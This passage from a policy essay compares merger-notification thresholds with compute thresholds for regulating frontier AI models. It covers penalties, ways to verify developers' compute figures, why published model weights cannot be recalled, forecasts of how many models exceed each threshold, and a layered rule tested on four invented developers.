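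But if regulators can review mergers late, a company that has followed every filing rule can never be quite sure its purchase is final. It may put off combining the two businesses, and a founder may get a lower price because the buyer fears a lawsuit. Undoing a merger is also hard on people who did nothing wrong, such as employees who have changed jobs and customers who have moved to a new system. According to Elkins and colleagues, the court's adviser in the Towercast case thought late review should remain an absolute exception.

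The strict test in Towercast partly reduces this uncertainty, since few small purchases leave a market with only competitors that depend on the buyer. Article 101 has no such protection. A legislature could also give companies certainty in exchange for information. The authority would have six months to object to a deal if the buyer sent it a short description, and no time limit otherwise. Buyers who reported harmless deals would soon be safe from challenge, and the authority would learn about more deals.

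### What silence costs

Fines for a missing filing apply only to firms that should have filed. The table gives the maximum penalties, with an example of a company that has 1 billion in annual turnover (in dollars or euros) and stays silent for a year:

| Law | Maximum penalty | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| US HSR Act | About $53,000 a day | $19 million |
| EU Merger Regulation | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover | €100 million |
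| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €30 million |
| California SB 53, large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation |
| New York RAISE Act, large developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation |
| New York RAISE Act, no disclosure statement | $1,000 a day, plus the unpaid share of the regulator's costs | $365,000, plus that share |

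Actual fines are usually far lower. The American agencies normally don't fine a company for a first honest mistake if it files promptly once it notices. In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million for combining their operations too early, a record at the time. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms group Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal too early. The fine was about 1.7 per cent of the purchase price, and the courts later reduced it.

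A penalty deters a firm only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the firm gains. If a merger that an authority would block is worth $60 million to the buyer, and the authority has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed $600 million. The American fine for failing to report a merger for a year is far below that, so the real deterrent is a forced sale. The European maximum would be enough for a company with more than €6 billion in turnover, if the Commission ever imposed it in full.

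The same calculation for AI gives very different results in the EU and California. If a developer with €1 billion in turnover understates its training compute and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine under the AI Act is up to €6 million. That would pay thirty employees €200,000 each for a year, and is at least comparable to the cost of testing and securing a model properly. The expected fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is up to $200,000, or about one employee's annual pay. California could charge several violations at once, and bad publicity may cost a developer more than any fine, but the statute alone gives it little financial reason to count its compute carefully.

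New York's penalty of $1,000 a day is even weaker. Morrison Foerster notes that a privately held large developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it in its disclosure statement. Some companies might pay the penalty to keep that list private. But the act also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and a court order to stop would matter more than the fine.

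German merger law penalises companies for completing a notifiable deal without clearance, but not for the failure to notify itself, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). An AI law could similarly reserve its largest fines for developers that release a covered model without the required tests, and treat a late form as a minor matter.

### Checking a developer's compute figure

Developers report their own compute figures, and neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has set up an independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

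In the EU, at least, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the compute, training time and energy used, even if the model is below 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission has the legal power to demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and it can fine a developer up to the same 3 per cent for a false or incomplete answer. But a developer that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to keep the documentation unless the model has systemic risk, so the records may be missing for an open-source model just below the threshold.

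Bills for computing time provide a rough check on the computation a developer reports. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and its cloud company billed it for 10 million chip-hours on chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the reported figure implies that they ran at 25 per cent of their peak. The usual range is 20 to 60 per cent, so the report is believable. But the same bills would fit any total between 7.2 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they aren't enough to establish which side of the threshold the model is on.

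If the invoices showed 20 million hours, the reported figure would imply 12.5 per cent, which is suspiciously low. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments that don't count towards the total, but the Commission would have good reason to ask for its training logs. Invoices can therefore expose a large understatement, but a small one could fall within the 30 per cent margin of error that the Commission accepts.

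Outsiders can check more if the developer has published the weights, because anyone can then count the parameters. A dense model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 24 trillion tokens. If the developer says it used 15 trillion, outsiders only have to verify that number.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or have independent experts do it, if the developer's documents aren't sufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must give access, which can extend to the source code. Test results can't prove how much compute went into a model, because better algorithms and distillation also raise scores. But a model that scores much higher than expected for its reported compute deserves a closer look. If it proves to be as capable as its scores indicate, the Commission can designate it regardless of how much compute was used.

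California and New York have no equivalent procedure for checking compute. Their attorneys general can subpoena documents during an investigation, but they need some reason to open one. According to Morrison Foerster, New York's new oversight office may add reporting requirements by regulation. It could presumably require frontier developers to report their compute, but probably not companies that deny being frontier developers, whose reports it would need most.

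### Employees and cloud companies

Engineers who work on a large training run usually know roughly how much compute it used, so employees are the most likely source of a tip about a false figure. SB 53 protects employees who report that a developer has broken the law, but only if they are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who keeps the computing logs may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

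Cloud companies have better records than any employee, because they already log the type of chips, the hours used and the power drawn for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable today. It also describes a proposal under which cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With the chips in the example running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, so an alert might come at 3.5 million.

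But many large developers own their data centres, and each cloud company sees only its own customers' use. A 2023 American executive order addressed the first problem by requiring reports on computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Its threshold was also high for this purpose. It was equivalent to 100,000 of the chips in the example, while 5,000 can bring a model close to the EU's threshold in less than two months. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that regulators require registration of clusters above set limits on computing speed or memory.

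Counting operations on the chip itself would be more precise. Some AI chips already contain counters, but chipmakers designed them to find faults, and a chip's owner may be able to alter the readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, regulators will have to rely on invoices, logs and people.

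A duty like the Remondis order would suit developers that a regulator has already caught. The regulator could require a developer that had understated its compute to report every training run above, say, 10^24 FLOP for the next three years, with the invoices attached. Other developers would have no extra paperwork.

### Why a published model cannot be recalled

If a developer breaks the AI Act, the Commission can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This works well for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone at once. If the developer has supplied copies to a few business customers, it knows who they are and can require them by contract to delete the files.

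Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses this control. The weights are an ordinary file. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the file takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a large memory stick. Anyone can copy it without telling the developer and run it without connecting to the developer's computers, so the developer can't switch it off. Other people will also have modified the model and published their own versions.

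An AI model that people have downloaded is harder to recall than a car, because the developer has no list of who has it and they lose nothing by keeping it. A carmaker can trace most of the owners, who want the fault repaired. People who want a model for something dangerous are the least likely to delete it. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

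An order against a published model would still greatly reduce its use, because the main download sites would remove it and companies in the EU would stop building it into their products. But the order wouldn't stop a determined criminal, and one user may be enough if the danger is a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

A legislature could therefore make early enquiries compulsory for these models. A developer that plans to publish its model's weights would have to send the regulator its compute calculation a month before release if the total, including the margin of error, might exceed the threshold. The regulator could then check the invoices and test the model before anyone downloads it. The delay would put the developer at a disadvantage, especially when competitors are about to release their own models, but it would apply only to models near or above the threshold that nobody can recall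 once they are released.

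## Setting the number and testing the whole rule

A low threshold makes officials read the paperwork for many harmless cases, while a high one lets more harmful cases through unless the authority can review individual cases below it. The right number therefore depends partly on the authority's other powers.

### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a country reviews 50 small deals a year that it could exempt by raising its threshold. Each filing costs the companies and the authority €40,000 together, or €2 million a year for all 50. One of the deals would do €3 million of harm, and the authority would stop it if the companies had to file. The reviews therefore save €1 million a year more than they cost, so the threshold should stay where it is.

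Suppose the authority also has a call-in power, and would find and stop the harmful deal 60 per cent of the time without compulsory filing. Filing then adds only the other 40 per cent of the benefit, or €1.2 million, and still costs €2 million, so the country should raise the threshold. But if the authority would find and stop the deal only 10 per cent of the time, filing adds €2.7 million and is worth keeping. In this example, the added benefit of filing equals its cost when the authority would stop the deal a third of the time without it.

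### Ireland's higher thresholds

Ireland raised its merger notification thresholds on 1 July 2026, relying on a call-in power to cover the deals it exempted. Before that, from 2019, companies had to notify a merger if their combined Irish turnover was at least €60 million and at least two of them had €10 million each. The new figures are €100 million and €15 million (Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, *Minister signs order to raise thresholds for mandatory merger notification*, 2026). A company with €300 million in Irish turnover that buys one with €12 million no longer has to notify.

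The Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), Ireland's merger authority, received 47 notifications in 2019. The Irish Times' *Competition body welcomes raised merger thresholds against backdrop of inflation* (2026) reports 68 in 2023, 82 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The CCPC (2026) attributes the growth partly to inflation, which lifted more companies above the unchanged thresholds. But the new thresholds are two-thirds and one-half higher than the old ones, far more than prices rose in those seven years, so Ireland was also choosing to review fewer deals.

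Geoffrey Gray, a member of the CCPC, expected notifications to fall by about half, from roughly 100 a year, Boyce reports. He said many of the deals the authority had been reviewing had very little effect on competition. About 70 per cent of the 2025 notifications went through a simplified procedure that took 12 to 15 business days on average, according to A&L Goodbody's *Ireland to raise merger notification thresholds*. The exempted deals probably come mostly from these easier cases, so the CCPC saves less work than the drop in notifications suggests.

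It is also giving up information. The CCPC got its call-in power from a 2022 law and first used it in early 2026, on the healthcare company Uniphar's purchase of TouchStore (A&L Goodbody, *Irish merger control in Q1 2026*, 2026). One call-in is little evidence of how well the authority will spot a harmful deal among 50 that companies used to report automatically. US agencies could still challenge the deals that became exempt there in 2001, but Wollmann found that investigations of them fell by more than 90 per cent. Ireland is a much smaller market, though, where officials may hear about deals more easily.

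The new thresholds have produced no results to judge yet. Matheson's *Irish merger control* reports that the CCPC received 44 notifications in the first half of 2026, up from 39 a year earlier, but that was before the change. Ireland could have hedged by asking for a one-page notice of any deal between the old and new thresholds, which would have removed most of the cost and kept most of the information.

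### Who can change the number

| Threshold | Who can change it | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| US HSR Act, deal value | The FTC, every year, by a formula tied to the size of the economy | From $50 million in 2001 to $133.9 million in 2026 |
| Ireland, turnover | The minister, at most once a year | 2019 and 2026 |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | None |
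| California SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million | The legislature | None; the Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 |

The American formula leaves nothing to lobby over, and companies can roughly predict next year's figure. Ireland's minister could have changed the thresholds every year but did not for seven years, and the CCPC's workload nearly doubled in that time. California's arrangement is the weakest, because the Department of Technology can recommend a change every year without any change being made.

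Raising a threshold is easier than lowering it. The CCPC told companies with a deal between the old and new figures that they could complete it after 1 July without notifying. At worst, this delayed a deal by a few weeks. If the EU lowered its compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the rules would cover models already released, including some whose weights anyone can download. The developers of those open models could write the required documents but couldn't secure copies people had already downloaded. A legislature that is unsure about the number should therefore start low and raise it later.

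A formula works well for monetary thresholds because inflation always lowers their real value, so a fixed figure catches smaller and smaller deals. A compute threshold, however, becomes outdated in two opposite ways. Growing training runs push more models above it, including ordinary ones, while better algorithms let increasingly capable models stay below it.

### How many models are above the line

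Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median, with the range that contained 90 per cent of the results:

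| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kumar and Manning used Epoch AI's database.

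There appears to be no public count from late 2026 to check these forecasts against. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP stops around the middle of 2025, when it had 33. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, so the forecast was on track in mid-2025. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26 FLOP.

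The list is uncertain. Epoch AI says another 22 models are probably below 10^25 but can't rule out that they are above it. Where developers publish too little, it often estimates compute from test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When it tested the method on models whose compute it knew, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. The true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

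Kumar and Manning expect their medians to be too low, since the database includes only notable models. The number of models subject to duties under the AI Act could still be smaller, because the Act doesn't cover, for example, a model that its developer offers only in China.

### How better algorithms age the number

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on changes in its models' pretraining loss since 2022. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model, before any later training, predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

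If better algorithms caused the change, a threshold that the EU chose with the models of 2023 in mind is becoming outdated much faster than before. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. Only efficiency lets a better model stay below the threshold, because more compute pushes it over, where the regulator can see it.

Other writers disagree about how much of the change was efficiency. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and much more compute within a few months. If so, the slope partly reflects catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. OpenAI could largely settle the question by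 publishing how much compute went into each of the 13 models, and a regulator could ask for those figures.

More direct estimates of efficiency exist, although they vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that roughly agree, including Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months and a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by a research institute that campaigns for strict limits on AI, puts the yearly improvement at 16- to 60-fold. The table applies these rates to a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today:

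| Rate of improvement | Compute for the same ability after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every eight months | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Fourfold a year | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| 16-fold a year | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold a year | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

MIRI's figure tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and a regulator that wants to know which capable models could fall below its threshold should do the same. However, the overall figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and it may include gains from distillation, where the parent model's compute doesn't count.

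Even at the slowest rate of efficiency gains, lowering the threshold to keep up is unworkable. To cover the same ability at the end of 2028 as in August 2025, when the duties began, the EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would exempt models more capable than those the law first covered.

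### Changing what the law measures

Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a rule covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest one so far would bring in about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That number is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing. But developers often keep their compute secret, so a company might not know what the threshold was. And if one developer trained a model with ten times the compute of any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold for everyone, although the other models would be no less dangerous. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or from its lead over the others.

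Another candidate is pretraining loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use it to set shared safety standards. Loss improves on compute in one respect, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, bringing the model closer to the limit. Developers can also forecast loss before training.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect what models learn later through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss in OpenAI's data despite almost three years of progress between them, so a threshold based on loss alone would hardly have distinguished them. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among downloadable reasoning models, ability at a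 fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does at the frontier. Loss scores from different developers also aren't comparable unless somebody tests all the models on the same text in the same way.

Loss could still be a useful second measure beside compute. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that legislatures provide for replacing a measure as well as updating its value. The EU has done so by letting the Commission add benchmarks and indicators to the compute figure through delegated acts. California would have to pass a new law to change its measure.

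### Four invented developers

A legislature could combine the tools from merger control into one rule:

> The full duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and, together with its affiliates, either has more than $500 million in yearly revenue or has raised more than $1 billion. Successive rounds of training count as one, whoever carries them out. A firm that obtains a model's weights and hires much of the team behind it takes on the developer's duties, and its own revenue counts. The regulator can extend the duties to a model below 10^26 FLOP that is about as capable as the best ones, after giving reasons and hearing the developer.

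Four invented developers show how this layered rule differs from the present laws:

- A has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $20 billion in revenue.
- B has used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It has only $40 million in revenue, but investors value it at $30 billion and have put in $3 billion. None of them controls it.
- C has distilled another company's model into one that is close to the frontier. The counted compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and C has $2 billion in revenue.
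- D has $50 billion in revenue and has never trained a large model. It licenses B's model, which B has already released in the EU, and hires most of B's staff.

All four offer their models in both the EU and California.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Layered rule | Tool that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Compute and group revenue |
| B | Full duties | Lighter duties, no civil penalties | Full duties | Value test |
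| C | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None | Full duties if the regulator designates the model | Call-in power |
| D | Normally none as the model's provider | Apparently none | Full duties | Aggregation rule |

The EU handles B better than California does because its rule doesn't depend on revenue. The value test only repairs a gap that California's revenue test created. Dropping the revenue test would be simpler, but then every small company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have the full duties, and there may be many such companies by 2030.

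California's law doesn't cover C, because C's compute is a twenty-fifth of the threshold. Its $2 billion in revenue makes no difference because the compute test comes first. The EU could cover C automatically by lowering its threshold to 4 × 10^24, but that would also bring in Qwen-2.5 72B and other models that are now far behind the best. Designation avoids this, but if the regulator needs four months to notice C's test scores, gather evidence and hear C's objections, C has no extra duties during those months.

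Neither the EU nor California looks at D's licence and its hiring together. Under the layered rule, the licence and the hiring count as one transaction, and D's $50 billion in revenue counts too.

Each of these cases fits one of the tools, so the test shows what the tools do but not how often a regulator would need them. The layered rule also has to handle harmless cases. Suppose that in 2029 a bank trains a customer-service model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model is years behind the best. The bank would have the full duties in all three systems. Only the EU would let it argue for an exemption, and there would be no deadline for an answer. The layered rule needs a similar exemption process, with a deadline for the regulator to reply.

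### Where AI differs from mergers

An AI regulator needs rules that add separate steps together, and powers to demand records, more than a merger authority does. A merger is a single event between known parties. Both sides sign the contract and know the price, and the authority needs to compare the deal with the threshold only once. A developer trains a model alone, and often nobody outside the company knows how much compute it used. The total can also rise after release if the developer trains the model further.

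However, AI regulators have far fewer cases than the American merger agencies, which receive about 2,000 notifications a year. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only twelve companies.

If ten officials spent two months examining each model or merger, 32 models a year would take about 53 full-time staff, whereas 2,000 mergers would take more than 3,300. An AI regulator could therefore look closely at nearly every model above the EU threshold. At the median forecast of 48 new models in 2028, it would need 80 staff, which is still manageable.

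Designation is harder than this suggests because the regulator has to search among hundreds of models below the threshold. However, it could use public test results to rule out most of them in an afternoon, rather than examine them all for two months, and ask the developers of the remaining few for more information. This makes case-by-case designation more practical for AI than a call-in power is for mergers, as long as developers publish test results or let others run the tests.

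The harm may also be harder to reverse, which is the best argument for a low threshold in AI law. A merger that raises prices does its damage gradually, so an authority that acts three years late can still prevent the rest. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and a cyberattack or an epidemic could do most of its damage before an authority began investigating. If the one harmful case in the earlier example did €300 million of damage instead of €3 million, and the call-in power caught 99 per cent of such cases, compulsory filing would still prevent another €3 million of harm a year on average, at a cost of €2 million.

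The case for a lower threshold assumes that the danger is real and that the duties above the threshold prevent it. Wollmann could count deaths and hospital admissions after dialysis mergers, but the worst harms from AI models are still forecasts, and somebody who thinks those forecasts are exaggerated will want a higher threshold. The duties also differ. A merger authority can block a deal or go to court to stop it, while a developer in California can publish its transparency report and release a dangerous model the same day. A lower threshold in California would therefore mostly produce information, but that information is cheap to provide, so the threshold could reasonably be low anyway.

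### The case against layering

Each layer of the combined rule needs its own records, so a developer near the thresholds would have to track its compute, its affiliates' revenue, the money it had raised and the training that earlier firms had done on any model it built on. Company A already has the full duties and employs many lawyers, so this would bring it no benefit and little extra burden. Most of the added work would fall on smaller firms that have to show they are outside the rule.

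Adding layers also adds mistakes. Suppose there are 200 harmless developers, and each of the three extra tools wrongly catches 2 per cent of them. Twelve developers a year would have duties they shouldn't have. If each spends $1 million on compliance, the mistakes cost $12 million a year, excluding the regulator's staff costs. That could be worth spending to cover C and D, but only if companies like them exist and the duties make them safer.

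Uncertainty is mainly a problem with the call-in power. Some companies in Ireland will presumably notify deals below the new thresholds voluntarily to be safe, which would cancel part of the saving Ireland wanted. An AI developer would be worse off than a merging company, because it would have to guess how a regulator would rate its model against competitors' unreleased ones.

Investors may dislike the uncertainty and the value test. A start-up that has raised $950 million might delay its next round to avoid the full duties, or borrow the money if loans don't count. A large firm might pay less for a licence-and-hire deal that came with a developer's duties, which would reduce what founders and early investors receive.

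These effects should be small while the duties are light. If full compliance costs B $3 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of the money it has raised. No investor who believes in a $30 billion valuation will withdraw over it. The objection would be much stronger if the law required a licence before training or let a regulator block a release, because a designation could then destroy most of a company's value. No study appears to measure how AI thresholds affect investment, so neither side has much evidence.

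Critics of layering could propose a simpler rule with a single threshold at 10^24 FLOP. Developers would send a one-page notice for every model above it, and the regulator could demand more information. A, B and C would all have to send the notice, so the regulator would learn about C without having to find it. No developer would have to add up its investors' money. The number of notices would grow every year, but a regulator can read a page quickly. The rule would still miss D, which has trained nothing, so the legislature would need at least one more clause for a firm that takes over a model together with the people who built it.
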